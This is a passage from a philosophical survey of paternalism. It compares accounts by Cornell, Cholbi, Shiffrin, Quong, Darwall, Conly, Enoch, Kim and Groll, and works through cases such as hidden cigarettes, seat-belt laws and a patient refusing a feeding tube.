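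Cornell also thinks that people can be paternalistic by accident. A father buys his grown daughter a business suit that he sincerely thinks she will enjoy, though she has no wish to work in an office. He doesn't mean to influence her, but the gift seems to imply a view about how she should live. Cornell's example of a park ranger is less convincing. The ranger bans climbing on some rocks to protect the lichens, and climbers who know about recent accidents there take the ban as paternalistic. Cornell says that an explanation may not remove the wrong, but once the climbers hear about the lichens, it seems more natural for them to admit that they misunderstood the ban. The daughter, though, may still feel that her father hasn't noticed who she is, even after she accepts that he meant well.

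Cornell proposes that an act is paternalistic if and only if it benefits another person in some way, though not necessarily on balance, and implicitly expresses that the agent knows better than that person what will benefit her. "Knowing better" includes having more willpower. An act's paternalism makes it impermissible to the extent that what it expresses is insulting, which depends on the circumstances.

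Whether an act implies that someone's judgment is poor depends partly on what else could justify it. Moving the clocks forward in summer gets people out of bed earlier for their own good, but the government can justify it on the grounds that nobody can change her working hours alone while everyone else keeps to the old ones, so the policy implies nothing about anyone's judgment. The implication also depends on whom the act affects. Hardly anyone objects to general tax subsidies for job training, but many critics called the American welfare reform of 1996 paternalistic when it required people on benefits to work. Cornell thinks they were responding to the implication that the poor, and particularly black people and unwed mothers, needed a push that other people didn't. Someone who locates the disrespect in the paternalist's motives could explain the same complaint by saying that the legislators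 had a low opinion of the poor, so the example doesn't settle the dispute with Shiffrin. It does show that a measure can be more insulting because of whom it singles out, even if it uses no more force.

In Cornell's own cigarette example, two friends who smoke have often planned to quit together. They are flying to northern Canada for two weeks of fishing, and one secretly leaves behind the cigarettes they had packed and admits it only after takeoff. Cornell thinks he may have done nothing impermissible. His behavior is forceful, but it happens once, and because he smokes too, he isn't claiming to be wiser in general. Cornell compares him with a friend who insists that quitting must be the smoker's own choice but constantly pressures her to quit. The second friend tapes pictures of her children to her cigarette packets, emails her photographs of ruined organs and, as the owner of the pharmacy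 on her block, charges her triple. She can still smoke whenever she likes, yet Cornell thinks this friend is almost surely treating her unacceptably.

That comparison is persuasive, and it fits Darwall's broccoli case, where the parents use no force. But Cornell's smokers both want to quit. The man going to the cabin doesn't want to quit, and his friend isn't a smoker quitting with him. Her act therefore implies both that he is weak about cigarettes and that she knows better than he does whether he should smoke at all.

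### Three rational powers

Cholbi thinks Cornell has the explanation backwards. In his view, paternalism is insulting because it intrudes on a person's rational will, her ability to choose and act for reasons. He builds on Shiffrin, Quong and Daniel Groll, who describes the paternalist as thinking that the other person will probably fail to exercise sound judgment. Cholbi adds a way to rank intrusions by the part of the will they affect.

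He distinguishes three powers. Recognition is the power to see something as worth considering. Discrimination is the power to weigh these things and settle on some of them as goals. Satisfaction is the power to carry out what one has settled on, including the self-control to do it.

Cholbi illustrates them with a recovered alcoholic who fears that her adult son will develop a drinking problem. All her methods are deceptive, so differences between them won't be due to some being violent and others not. She could interfere with recognition by trying to keep the idea of drinking from him, eating with him only in restaurants that don't serve alcohol, changing the channel when advertisements for it come on, and meddling in his friendships until none of his friends drink. She could interfere with discrimination by exaggerating the dangers of alcohol. Or, if he has already decided not to drink,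 she could interfere only with satisfaction by hiding a hard-drinking companion's call inviting him to a bar.

Cholbi ranks interference with recognition as the worst and interference with satisfaction as the least bad. What the son recognizes determines what he has to weigh, and what he decides determines what he then has to carry out. When his mother hides the invitation, she is helping along a plan he made, but when she keeps him ignorant of alcohol, she settles which plans he could make and so takes over more of what makes him who he is. She also shows more mistrust, because she won't even risk letting him think about the question.

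The ranking holds only among intrusions with the same goal. A person may mind being hindered from attending the church of her choice much more than being misled about brands of pasta. The ranking also does not determine how bad an act is overall. Cholbi says that tying someone to a chair to keep her from a dessert may be worse overall than lying to her about how good it is, although the lie is worse as paternalism. A large enough benefit can justify any of these intrusions, but deeper intrusions require larger benefits.

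By this test, the woman in the cigarette example has interfered with satisfaction. The man has considered smoking and decided in favor of it, and she has only removed the means. If she had frightened him with invented statistics until he left the packet at home, she would have interfered with discrimination, which Cholbi thinks is worse.

This result also counts against Cholbi's claim that his ranking explains why hard paternalism is generally more objectionable than soft. On his account, hard paternalism is worse because it intercedes in the power of discrimination. But the woman is a hard paternalist, and she has left the smoker's discrimination as it was, since he still thinks the pleasure is worth the risk. Cholbi could reply that she mistrusts the smoker's discrimination, and no doubt she does. But Cholbi holds that the wrong varies with the mistrust an act shows, not the mistrust the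 paternalist feels, and that someone who mistrusts a deeper power should, other things equal, interfere with a shallower one. His ranking is better at measuring how far a paternalist has reached into someone's thinking than how thoroughly she has disregarded a decision he has already made.

### Changing the cigarette case

The four accounts come apart when the details of the case change.

| Account | What wrongs the smoker | If the friend is right about his good | If she thinks his judgment on this is as good as hers | If he never finds out |
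|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shiffrin | She puts her judgment in place of his because she thinks hers is better | He is still wronged | No paternalistic wrong | He is still wronged |
| Quong | She acts on a low view of his ability to run his life, and so treats him as less than an equal | He is still wronged | No paternalistic wrong | He is still wronged |
| Cornell | Her act implies that she knows better than he does | He is still wronged if the implication is insulting | He may still be wronged, since the implication may remain | Unclear |
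| Cholbi | She intrudes on his rational will | He is still wronged | Cholbi thinks she can't consistently believe this | He is still wronged |

Being right doesn't excuse her on any of these accounts, though a large enough benefit might justify what she did. Thinking well of him in general doesn't excuse her either, because, as Cholbi points out, a paternalist needs to think her judgment better only on the matter at hand. She may ask his advice about her mortgage and still think he has poor judgment about tobacco.

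The case is harder if she thinks well of his judgment about smoking too. She believes that he has weighed the pleasure against the risk as sensibly as anyone could and that a reasonable person might choose either way, but she would prefer him to have the longer life. Cholbi says that paternalists must think their own judgment superior, because they would otherwise contradict themselves in believing that they were warranted in substituting it. But it seems consistent to think two choices equally reasonable and still push someone toward one of them for his sake. Shiffrin and Quong would have to say that she isn't being paternalistic, so the smoker could complain only about his property and perhaps her secrecy. Cornell can say more, because anyone who saw her do it would naturally take her to be claiming that she knew best. Cholbi could answer similarly, since he allows that people can be paternalistic,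 like cruel, without intending to be.

Secrecy causes more difficulty for Cornell. Suppose the man assumes that he left the cigarettes on the kitchen table, and nobody ever tells him otherwise. His friend's motive is the same as before, so nothing changes for Shiffrin or Quong. Nothing changes for Cholbi either, whose examples are all successful deceptions. But it is not obvious that an act can insult someone when neither he nor anyone else ever learns of it. Even when people insult someone behind his back, somebody else usually hears the insult.

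Cornell could say that her act has the meaning a reasonable observer would give it, even if no one is watching. He relies on something like this when he says that reasonable perception, not intent, decides whether an act looks like help. But then the smoker's complaint would depend on how a bystander would have interpreted the scene, which seems a roundabout explanation of what his friend did to him. The view may also imply that paternalists could make their behavior less insulting by hiding it better. Cornell is right that openness doesn't solve the problem. He says a cafeteria that arranged its food to encourage healthy choices would still be paternalistic if it put up signs telling customers so. But most people would think that the woman's silence made things worse, and a theory based on expression doesn't readily explain why.

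### When the low opinion is accurate

All four accounts face the same objection. Suppose the woman has known the smoker for twenty years. She has sat with him through two bouts of pneumonia. After each one he said he wished he had never started smoking, and she has watched him start again. Her belief that he will choose badly this weekend is true, and she has excellent evidence for it. It seems strange to call such a belief an insult, and it isn't clear why acting on it should be one. Cholbi raises this objection against his own view, saying that it may seem to require dishonesty or make-believe by asking us to trust people we know to be untrustworthy.

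This objection is especially strong against Quong's view. If equality rests on a capacity to pursue one's own good, the woman can say she has never doubted that her friend has it. She thinks he is using it badly, as he does whenever someone offers him a cigarette.

One answer is to appeal to modesty. People who are sure they know better are often wrong, so perhaps she should assume that the mistake is hers. Barilan (2011), in *Respect for Personal Autonomy, Human Dignity, and the Problems of Self-Directedness*, considers this as a pragmatic policy for doctors whose patients harm themselves, and finds that it fails in cases where the foolishness of a choice is plain to everyone, or where the person himself confesses to regret or shame. Continuing to profess humility in those cases would be misplaced and even cruel. The smoker has told his friend more than once that he regrets smoking, so we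 can hardly expect her to conclude that he may know something she doesn't.

Cornell replies that a remark can be insulting even if it is true. A man whom a stranger in the street calls overweight can object without disputing the fact. Respect for people can require us to look past their failings, or at least not to assert them publicly. But Cornell says he shouldn't necessarily object if his wife occasionally makes him eat something healthier, because everyone sometimes misjudges their own good, and it is arrogant to be unable to bear any reminder of this. In his view, paternalism becomes objectionable when it begins to imply the paternalist's wholesale superiority.

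This shows that accuracy is not a complete defense. But the stranger's offense is saying aloud something he should have kept to himself, and the woman never voiced her opinion. If she wronged the smoker, she did so by acting on that opinion, and an argument for tact doesn't explain why acting on it was wrong.

Cholbi has a better reply. He borrows Ian Carter's idea of opacity respect, which means declining to count differences in people's abilities as reasons for how we treat them, provided they meet a certain minimum. We can't help noticing who is sensible, but we can refuse to use what we notice. Cholbi compares this with a judge's duty to set aside hearsay. The comparison greatly weakens the charge of make-believe, because a judge who excludes hearsay needn't pretend that she never heard it. Likewise, the woman may go on believing that her friend is a fool about cigarettes, as long as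 she doesn't count that as a reason to go through his bag.

Cholbi thinks that when someone falls below the minimum, efforts to protect or restore his rational agency should replace respect for it. He admits that addiction can make it hard to tell whether someone meets the minimum. But a person who meets it can choose badly and still have a claim to respect, because the ability to choose for reasons is by its nature one that people can exercise well or badly. Cholbi cites Isaiah Berlin, who attacked the idea that rational agency deserves respect only while it works perfectly.

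This reply doesn't fit Cholbi's further claim that when we ask others to respect our goals, we ask them to suppose that those goals rest on adequate reasons. The smoker's friend has good evidence that his goals don't, so for her this would be make-believe after all. Cholbi does better when he says that we treat another person's will as authoritative "for no other reason than that it is her will". But then the explanation no longer depends on the quality of the smoker's judgment. His friend was wrong to act on her low opinion of his judgment in a matter where she should have set it aside, but the opinion was neither false nor insulting in itself. This is much closer to Darwall's view than to the view that the disrespect lies in the paternalist's judgment.

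Barilan separates the two issues in another way. He thinks bioethicists are too quick to call a choice autonomous just because a free, informed and competent person has made it. On his view, autonomy also requires sincere self-criticism about the things that matter most in life and openness to other people's reasons. He therefore thinks that forcing a competent person to stop harming himself irrationally can offend his human dignity without disrespecting his autonomy. Using Darwall's notion of recognition respect, he argues that we have some duty to help people with their autonomous projects when there is no reason against it, while a foolish choice entitles a person only to non-interference. Although his argument relies heavily on the idea of dignity, he shows how someone can think as badly of the smoker's choice as his friend does and still hold that she should return the cigarettes she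 took, even though she has no duty to drive him to the shop for more.

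## Views that reject disrespect as the main objection

Mill firmly opposed paternalism toward adults, but he did not rest his case on disrespect. He wrote in *On Liberty* that a person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant" for using power against his will. In *Mill versus Paternalism*, Arneson takes this ban to be absolute. Feinberg would let the state stop someone from harming himself if his choice is substantially nonvoluntary, or restrain him long enough to find out whether it is. Arneson considers even this a severe hedging of what Mill meant. Mill was also a utilitarian, so he had to explain why overruling people for their own good is never worth it.

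### Who knows best

Mill's explanation begins with what the person knows. If a man about to cross a damaged bridge might fall but isn't certain to, Mill thinks a passer-by should warn him and then let him cross, because only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. An engineer may know far more about the timbers, but she doesn't know how much crossing tonight matters to him.

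This is more plausible than the claim that people are experts on their own health, since many plainly aren't. It is also a good argument against interference by officials, who know even less than the engineer about what matters to the man. Mill thought that the public has to rely on general presumptions about people when it interferes in private conduct, and that it usually interferes wrongly. He also thought choosing for oneself is part of a good life. Together these points explain why a warning is usually better than a ban, and why meddling by strangers so often turns out badly.

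But suppose the man's sister is beside him and knows he is going to cross only because he told his friends he would. She may well judge better than he does whether crossing is worth the risk. Mill's argument gives her a reason to be cautious, but if she is right, it doesn't explain why it would be wrong for her to hold on to his coat.

A follower of Mill could go further and say that a person's aims determine what is good for her, so nobody else could know better. Kious (2016), in *Respect for autonomy*, calls this the agent-constitution of the good. It implies that if a diabetic autonomously decides not to take insulin, taking it isn't in her interest. Kious argues that the view is false and that autonomous people can be mistaken about their good even when it seems to depend only on their aims. He thinks the view looks true because we tend not to notice what constrains a person's good when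 her decision is private and affects only her. If he is right, an absolute ban on paternalism can at best be a useful rule for a society that can't reliably tell good paternalists from bad ones.

### Saving people from their own choices

Conly (2013), in *Against Autonomy*, also judges paternalism by its results, but reaches the opposite conclusion. She would ban cigarettes and trans-fats, make restaurants serve smaller portions, raise legally required savings and limit how much debt people can run up. She relies on research in psychology and behavioral economics suggesting that people often reason too badly to reach their own goals. She says she wants to help them reach those goals, and she doubts that education will do it. About a fifth of American adults smoked when she was writing, despite the warnings, and she thinks most of them probably wished they didn't.

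Conly's main example is a man who is about to swallow anti-freeze, thinking it is a sports drink. She would tell him what it was, and if he didn't believe her she would grab his arm, however indignant he became. She thinks it would be gratuitous cruelty to let him drink it out of respect for a competent adult's judgment. In her view, many ordinary choices are essentially the same. A motorcyclist who rides without a helmet may have heard about the risk, but he only "sort of" knows it, because he doesn't vividly imagine living with the injury. She finds no clear line between being informed and being ignorant, or between pricing people out of smoking and making it illegal. She concludes that we can determine when paternalism is acceptable only by comparing its benefits and drawbacks.

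Darwall need not object to the anti-freeze rescue, because the man hasn't chosen to drink anti-freeze, so stopping him is soft paternalism. Conly extends the case to the smoker on the grounds that there is no sharp line between the two, but there is no sharp line between childhood and adulthood either, and nobody infers that we may treat adults as children. Her argument is more effective against people who think that benefit counts for nothing once a choice is voluntary enough, but counts in full when the choice is slightly less voluntary. They would have to say that one more glass of wine, by making a man's choice slightly less voluntary, could determine whether saving his life is any reason to stop him.

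She also says that respect can become "a justification for inhumanity", because people are usually allowed to choose badly on the grounds that they should suffer the results. Some people do think this, but it isn't part of Darwall's account. A woman who lets her brother put his savings into a restaurant can still warn him beforehand and take him in if it fails.

The philosopher Jason Hanna defends paternalism more generally in *In Our Best Interest* (2018), arguing that we may intervene in a person's affairs when doing so serves her best interest and wrongs no one else. The legal scholar Duncan Kennedy, writing about contract and tort law, claimed that the basis of paternalism is empathy or love. Kennedy's claim counts against the view that contempt motivates paternalists, and many parents and doctors would recognize themselves in it. But it doesn't answer Darwall, who accepts that the parents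 in his broccoli example care about their daughter. If they also have empathy, they presumably feel how much she minds being told what to eat, but they still tell her.

### Answering the charge of insult

Anyone who defends paternalism broadly needs an answer to Shiffrin and Quong, who think it wrongs competent adults by slighting their judgment. A defender can admit that paternalists expect people to choose badly, but reply that believing what the evidence supports is no insult. The belief can also apply to everyone, including the paternalist. A legislator who votes to ban cigarettes, for example, may be quite sure that she would smoke if she could. Conly attributes the same weaknesses to people in general, and infers that these weaknesses give no group a right to rule the rest.

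Quong would reply that acting on a negative judgment about people's reasoning or willpower treats them as less than equals. *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) denies that the state diminishes anyone's moral status by acting on such a judgment when it is justified. General laws are also less likely than personal interference to stigmatize people, because they distinguish less finely between individuals. The article accepts that citizens may have reason to worry about contempt or a sense of superiority among policy-makers. But a defender of paternalistic laws can say that this is a complaint about the policy-makers, and that their contempt doesn't make a law that saves lives any less worth having.

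Finally, a defender of paternalism can treat any remaining insult as one drawback among others. Most people would put up with a rather rude surgeon if she was the one most likely to save their leg.

These replies are persuasive against the idea that paternalism is wrong because of what the paternalist thinks of people. Darwall could accept nearly all of them. The legislator who thinks no better of herself than of other smokers may still never have asked whether their smoking is hers to decide about. In *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?*, Fox (2019) denies that paternalism carries any special insult but says that it is one form that a lack of recognition respect can take, so the objection from respect doesn't depend on the insult. He thinks the search for a special insult has confused philosophers, some of whom no longer require a paternalist to be acting for the other person's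 sake.

### Acting on a true belief

Enoch (2016), in *What's Wrong With Paternalism*, uses the theory of knowledge to examine the paternalist's low opinion of another person's judgment. Evidentialists hold that what a person should believe depends only on her evidence. If a woman has excellent evidence that her friend will spend a loan on drugs, she should believe that he will, even though he is her friend. Some philosophers reject evidentialism because they think practical stakes matter too. Perhaps a cook needs more evidence to be justified in believing that a sandwich contains no nuts if an allergic child is about to eat it. A critic of paternalism might hope that moral stakes similarly raise the amount of evidence needed to think badly of someone's judgment. Enoch argues that this won't work either.

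He therefore looks for the fault in how the woman acts on her belief. As van Oosterum explains his view, she denies the value of her friend's autonomy over his own life if she refuses the loan because of what she believes and ignores him when he asks what business it is of hers how he spends the money. His autonomy gives her what Joseph Raz called an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on some other reason. Raz's example is Ann, a banker who must decide about an investment at the end of an exhausting day. Her tiredness is a reason not to act on her assessment of the investment, even though it doesn't make the investment any worse. Likewise, the woman may be right that the loan would harm her friend and still have a reason not to refuse it on those grounds.

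Enoch's view differs slightly from Darwall's. Enoch thinks the woman acts on a reason she should have set aside. But she could learn to set such reasons aside without thinking she was accountable to her friend for doing so, and Darwall would say that she still didn't respect him. The size of the difference depends on what Enoch means by autonomy, and van Oosterum notes that it is unclear whether he has a particular conception in mind. If autonomy is only something valuable in the friend's life, it is hard to see why it should exclude the harm from consideration instead of being weighed against it. If autonomy includes the friend's claim to decide how he spends his money, Enoch keeps most of the objection from respect but drops the idea that paternalism is insulting.

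### Asking people for their reasons

Kim (2023), in *Paternalism, respect and dialogue*, criticizes both sides. Some defenders of paternalism say we may overrule a choice if a perfectly rational person wouldn't have made it. Kim tests this view on professional boxing, using Loïc Wacquant's ethnography of boxers on the South Side of Chicago. The boxers know that others exploit them, but they expect exploitation in any job. They don't have to ingratiate themselves with anyone to win, and each believes he will be the exception who becomes rich and famous.

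Suppose officials want to ban boxing, and claim that a boxer called Jim would agree with them if he were ideally rational. Kim imagines this ideal Jim, who knows general facts about the world but not how much he enjoys risk or what other jobs he could get. He might want a ban to protect himself from his own bad judgment. But he might just as easily want boxing to remain legal, because he may turn out to love it, and he can stay out of the ring if he doesn't. Rationality alone doesn't settle which he would choose, so the officials have ranked safety above having more options themselves and attributed that ranking to Jim.

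Kim then argues against the anti-paternalists that accepting whatever people say about their own interests, without trying to understand it, is how we treat small children and people who are joking. When someone we regard as an equal disagrees with us about something serious, we want to know why, since one of us must have missed something. Kim therefore thinks that respect requires officials, doctors and others with a duty of care to discuss people's reasons with them, and that such a discussion is paternalistic if nobody asked for it. In one example, a woman tells her brother that everything is fine with her boyfriend. He doubts it and offers to discuss it over coffee.

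This is a good criticism of indifference. Someone who would watch a neighbor step onto a broken bridge without saying anything doesn't show him much respect. But Kim treats a choice as a claim about what is good for the chooser, which other people should then test. Darwall would say this mistakes a demand for testimony. The sister may be telling her brother that the subject is closed, and she can do that without convincing him that she is happy. Kim also concedes that people often feel unable to leave such conversations for fear of seeming irrational, and the pressure would be greater if the person asking could ban their sport. The parents in Darwall's example could defend all their urging by saying they were only trying to understand why their daughter doesn't want broccoli.

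### Values a person could come to share

Another defense of paternalism tries to avoid imposing anyone else's values. In a recent classification, paternalism is internal if it appeals to values the person holds deep down, or would hold if she thought more clearly, and that she could recognize as authoritative by deliberating. It is external if the values come from elsewhere. For example, a doctor is an external paternalist if he gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness because most of society thinks the patient's religion is mistaken.

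The main example of internal paternalism is Mr. R., a forty-two-year-old man who has fallen from a horse. He is paralyzed from the neck down and will need a ventilator for the rest of his life. A few days after the accident, with his mental capacities intact, he asks the doctors to disconnect it. But two years earlier he had imagined such an accident and told his wife that she and their children mattered most to him and that he would never prefer death to life. An intern thinks the trauma has left him not himself, and recommends refusing his request for now.

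She isn't asking him to live by her values. If he talks the decision through over an extended period and still wants to die, she thinks the doctors should give way and accept that this may be what he really wants. Davies (2017), in *Paternalism and evaluative shift*, makes a related argument about values that a person doesn't have yet. He thinks several persuasive objections to paternalism lose force if the person's outlook is going to change significantly.

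Kim doubts that anyone can reliably separate a person's stable character from whatever is distorting his judgment. A boxer's tolerance for risk may be part of who he is, or he may not appreciate what a brain injury would be like. Similarly, Mr. R.'s earlier remark may have expressed his deepest values, or only the confidence of a man who had never been paralyzed. If the intern hopes he will live, she will find it easy to believe that the remark expressed his deepest values.

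Even if she is right about his values, she doesn't fully answer Darwall's objection. Mr. R. has told the doctors what he wants, and they would be overruling him by appeal to a better version of himself. But only the actual Mr. R. can make demands, complain or accept an apology. The doctors would also be keeping him on a machine against his will, which is a greater interference than declining a request.

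The intern's argument is better as a reason to wait. The doctors could ask Mr. R. to wait two weeks and promise to disconnect the ventilator if he still wants them to. They would then be treating the decision as his, which they wouldn't be if they refused to say how long he had to keep asking. His earlier remark would matter more if he had meant it as an instruction, like Ulysses's order that his crew tie him to the mast and ignore him when he begged to be untied. But Mr. R. told his wife how he felt without asking her to hold him to it.

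### Seat belts and the weight of the objection

Conly points out that seat-belt laws are widely accepted, even though they apply to sober, rational and competent adults. Fastening a seat belt takes a couple of seconds and can save the driver's life. The laws also apply to millions of people, so if Darwall's objection condemned them, many readers would conclude that the objection was flawed.

Seat-belt laws have other purposes, such as sparing families and hospitals, but suppose a government cares only about the drivers' own safety. Most drivers would wear a belt anyway. Others want to be safe but forget, and the law helps them do what they want. A few know the risk, dislike belts and would rather go without one, and they can most clearly complain of hard paternalism.

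Suppose there are a hundred thousand such drivers. Each driver's complaint is about how the government treats her, and no one suffers the total, so we shouldn't multiply a small disrespect by a hundred thousand and weigh the result against the lives saved. But the government can't answer her just by citing the lives of other drivers. If it includes her only because a law with exemptions would be impossible to enforce, it is overruling her for their sake, which isn't paternalism toward her. As for her own good, the government is asking for two seconds of her time in return for a better chance of surviving a crash. She has some complaint, but it seems slight.

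Saying that there is always some objection to hard paternalism is very different from saying that the objection is always decisive. Van Oosterum describes the first claim as the mainstream view, and Cholbi likewise treats paternalism as a powerful but not decisive objection to a policy. Exclusionary reasons make the two claims hard to separate, because an exclusionary reason takes the reasons it excludes out of consideration, however weighty they are, rather than outweighing them.

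Van Oosterum presses this point against Jonathan Parry, who thinks that competent people can rule out their own good as a justification for what others do to them, much as they can give or withhold consent. Tom, the young man who wants to kill himself over a disappointment, has competently refused his friends' help. On Parry's account, they seem unable to justify stopping him by saying that it would be good for him to live. Nor, presumably, could a government justify a seat-belt law to a driver who objects to it by saying that it keeps him safe. Parry could say that the power covers only smaller benefits, but he would then have to compare the size of a benefit with the importance of the refusal. Van Oosterum thinks we should simply weigh the reasons for and against intervening from the start.

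Darwall's text supports the claim that there is always some objection to hard paternalism within the limits of a person's authority, but not that this objection always outweighs the benefits. He does say that the parents in his example disrespect their daughter if they treat her will as less than decisive, but the example is about what she eats for dinner. He also says that people have such authority only within certain limits, and that a constraint against violating someone's autonomy may be pro tanto. When he calls paternalism "primarily a failure of respect", he is ranking the objections to it, not weighing them against a benefit such as saving a life. He doesn't say how large a benefit would have to be to outweigh the objection.

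His account still affects what a government owes the people it overrules. A legislature has to be able to defend a seat belt law to a driver who dislikes belts, and it probably can, since hardly anyone's idea of a good life depends on driving without one. It would have a harder time defending Conly's cigarette ban to a 70-year-old man who has always known the risks and counts smoking among his chief pleasures.

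## Is the wrong an ignored right to decide or a low opinion of someone's judgment?

Most paternalists treat another person's decision as theirs to make and also expect her to make it badly. Darwall thinks the first is the main wrong. Quong and Shiffrin object to the low opinion of her judgment, although part of Shiffrin's account is close to Darwall's. It helps to look at cases in which a paternalist has only one of these faults, and *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (Groll, 2012) provides several.

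Groll's main example is Bob, a stroke patient who won't get enough nutrition to survive without an operation to insert a feeding tube. Bob understands that the risks are minimal and the benefits substantial, but he doesn't think the operation is worth the risk, and he refuses it. Groll assumes everyone will agree that the doctor shouldn't operate, though she may try to change Bob's mind. If she operates anyway, she acts paternalistically, even if she took his wishes very seriously and found them only slightly outweighed by the benefits of the tube.

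Groll then changes one detail. The doctor again weighs Bob's refusal as one of the things that affect how well his life goes, but this time it is decisive. She tells him she has decided he shouldn't have the operation, because he doesn't want it. Groll imagines Bob, surprised and upset, replying, "It was not your decision to make!"

Bob got what he asked for because he asked for it. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we respect people's autonomy and avoid paternalism when we help them achieve their aims. By that standard, the doctor has done nothing wrong. She hasn't restricted Bob's liberty or made him worse off, so if he has a complaint, it must be about how she reached her conclusion.

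### Settling a question and tipping a balance

Groll explains the complaint by distinguishing two ways a person's will can be decisive. It is structurally decisive when it settles what someone else must do by excluding considerations of that person's own good. It is substantially decisive when it settles the matter only by outweighing everything else in a judgment about what is good for that person. Bob's refusal should have been structurally decisive, but his doctor treated it as substantially decisive.

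Some invented numbers make the difference clearer. Suppose the tube would raise Bob's well-being by 6 units and overruling him would lower it by 8. Operating would leave him 2 units worse off, so the doctor refrains. Suppose also that half of the harm from overruling him is distress, and the other half is the loss of control over his own life. Groll thinks such control is plausibly part of a person's good. The hospital then obtains a sedative that prevents the distress. The harm falls to 4, so operating would now leave Bob 2 units better off, and the doctor operates even though Bob hasn't changed his mind or said anything new.

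If the doctor had treated Bob's refusal as structurally decisive, the sedative would have made no difference, because she wouldn't have been comparing the two numbers. Counting the harm of overruling him as 50 instead of 8 wouldn't be enough, just as it wasn't enough for the parents in the broccoli case to give their daughter's independence more weight. But it should make a difference if Bob changes his mind. If he agreed to the operation tomorrow, his earlier refusal would no longer rule it out, whatever the numbers were.

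This is why Bob can complain even though she left him alone. His refusal protected him only while the numbers supported it, and she saw no need to ask him again if they changed.

Groll agrees with Darwall that a demand isn't a kind of testimony. He points out that it makes sense to tell someone that you know no good will come of what they demand, but that their demanding it gives you a reason to do it.

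Groll says that his idea owes a clear debt to Raz's exclusionary reasons and Darwall's second-personal reasons. Darwall had already used second-personal reasons to explain paternalism in 2006, in the article that contains the broccoli case, although Groll says that, to his knowledge, neither philosopher had applied his own idea in this way. Groll adds the case of a paternalist who doesn't oppose the other person. The parents in the broccoli case keep urging their daughter, while Bob's doctor does what Bob wants but still ignores his authority.

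Weighing someone's wishes as part of his good isn't always a fault. Groll thinks it is the right way to decide for Carl, his example of an incompetent patient. Bob can object to it because he is competent and the decision is his.

### Paternalism without opposition

Many philosophers define paternalism as acting against someone's will for her own good. Bob's second doctor doesn't act paternalistically by this definition, and Groll gives two further reasons to doubt the definition.

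Groll calls one problem for the usual definition the No Will problem. Sabina is secretly paying off her friend Ernest's debts. He would be very upset if he found out, but it has never occurred to him that anyone might do this. He therefore has no will on the matter for her to oppose. She still seems to be acting paternalistically, especially if she takes care to hide it from him. Similarly, Bob's doctor couldn't avoid paternalism by operating before she told him that he needed a tube. A defender of the usual definition could say that Sabina acts against what Ernest would want if someone asked him. Groll allows that this might work, but worries that it could make too many actions paternalistic.

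The other is the Accidental Concordance problem. Suppose Ernest desperately wants Sabina to pay his debts but hasn't got around to asking her, and she pays them without considering what he wants. She has done what he wanted only by luck, and Groll thinks she shows at least a paternalistic attitude. Groll can stipulate that Ernest is too embarrassed to ask and would like her to deal with the problem without consulting him. This would answer the objection that Ernest wants her to pay only if he gives permission, and that she has therefore gone against his will.

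With that stipulation, Ernest didn't want her to consult him and she didn't, so it is hard to see what he could hold against her. At most he could complain that she would have done the same if he had hated the idea. Bob has the same complaint about his second doctor, but his is more serious because he had told the doctor what he wanted.

Groll therefore proposes the decisive reason criterion. By this criterion, a person acts paternalistically toward someone when she acts for his good but doesn't treat his will as structurally decisive about what she should do. Sabina is paternalistic in both versions of her story, and Bob's doctor is paternalistic whether or not she operates.

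The criterion also makes it paternalistic to decide for an incompetent patient, which is often what someone ought to do. Groll accepts this. He says that little depends on the word "paternalism", and that the criterion shows only why paternalists owe us a justification, which some of them can easily give.

### How much can a refusal exclude?

In the invented example, a structurally decisive refusal would have stopped the doctor whether the tube was worth 6 to Bob or 600. Van Oosterum therefore objects that Groll's view, like Parry's, would forbid Tom's friends to stop him from killing himself. If Groll replies that a large enough benefit can outweigh a refusal, the refusal no longer excludes anything. Raz warned that exclusionary reasons would no longer be distinctive if they had to compete in weight with the reasons they exclude.

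A defender of Groll could limit what a refusal excludes. In one of Raz's examples, Colin promises his wife to decide about their son's education solely on the basis of the boy's interests. The promise excludes other considerations, but not justice to other people. Perhaps a refusal could similarly exclude ordinary benefits but not the prevention of death. Van Oosterum finds this limit arbitrary, since excruciating pain might seem just as good a limit. He also points out that if other people set the limit by deciding how much pain or pleasure is at stake, they take back some of the control that exclusion was supposed to give the person who refused.

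Groll's own example raises another difficulty for that limit. Bob will die without the tube, yet few people think his doctor may force it on him. If stopping Tom is justified and operating on Bob isn't, the reason can't simply be that Tom's life is at stake.

Van Oosterum's own proposal is to weigh the reasons from the start, so that other facts can strengthen or weaken them. On his view, the reason to stop Tom is stronger because the rest of his life, which might be good, is under threat, and the reason to leave him alone is weaker because the choice doesn't seem very important even to him. This explains why we may stop Tom. But the same view would give Bob's doctor a reason to consider how much his refusal means to him. He has said only that the operation isn't worth the risk. If she found that a rather casual thing to say about his life, Bob, who had thought he only had to say no, would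 have to persuade her that he felt strongly enough.

An authority theorist can avoid that result by saying that Bob's refusal exercises a right that others may infringe only in exceptional circumstances. She still has to say which circumstances are exceptional, and if they include the prospect of death, she must explain why Bob's death doesn't qualify. One answer is that Tom expects to change his mind, while nothing suggests that Bob expects to change his.

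### Eleanor and Zella

The decisive reason criterion includes both good and bad paternalism, so Groll needs a further account of what makes some of it wrong. He begins with what he calls the authority account, which says that paternalism is unjustified when the paternalist doesn't treat someone's will as structurally decisive even though that person has the authority to make a demand about the matter. This is the natural explanation of Bob's case, and it is essentially Darwall's.

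Groll tests Darwall's account with the example of Eleanor, who owns a large company and is considering banning trans fats in its cafeteria solely for her employees' good. She surveys them, and they unanimously oppose the ban, though for no particularly good reasons. She imposes it anyway. Groll expects many people to find this unjustified. But he thinks she could justifiably have imposed the same ban to save money, or because her conscience wouldn't let her contribute to unhealthy eating. So the employees have no general right to trans fats at work, and it isn't obvious what they could have had the authority to demand.

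The best answer he finds is that they could demand that Eleanor not make decisions solely out of concern for their good. This also explains what Bob can demand of his doctor. He can refuse an operation, but he can't necessarily insist on one, since the doctor may have reasons for not operating that have nothing to do with him. He can insist, though, that she not refuse merely because she thinks the operation would be bad for him.

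Groll has two doubts about this answer. It gives a very extensive right to everyone whose will is intact, as he puts it, and people can see that Eleanor is in the wrong without having any view about such rights. His main objection, though, rests on the case of a second employer.

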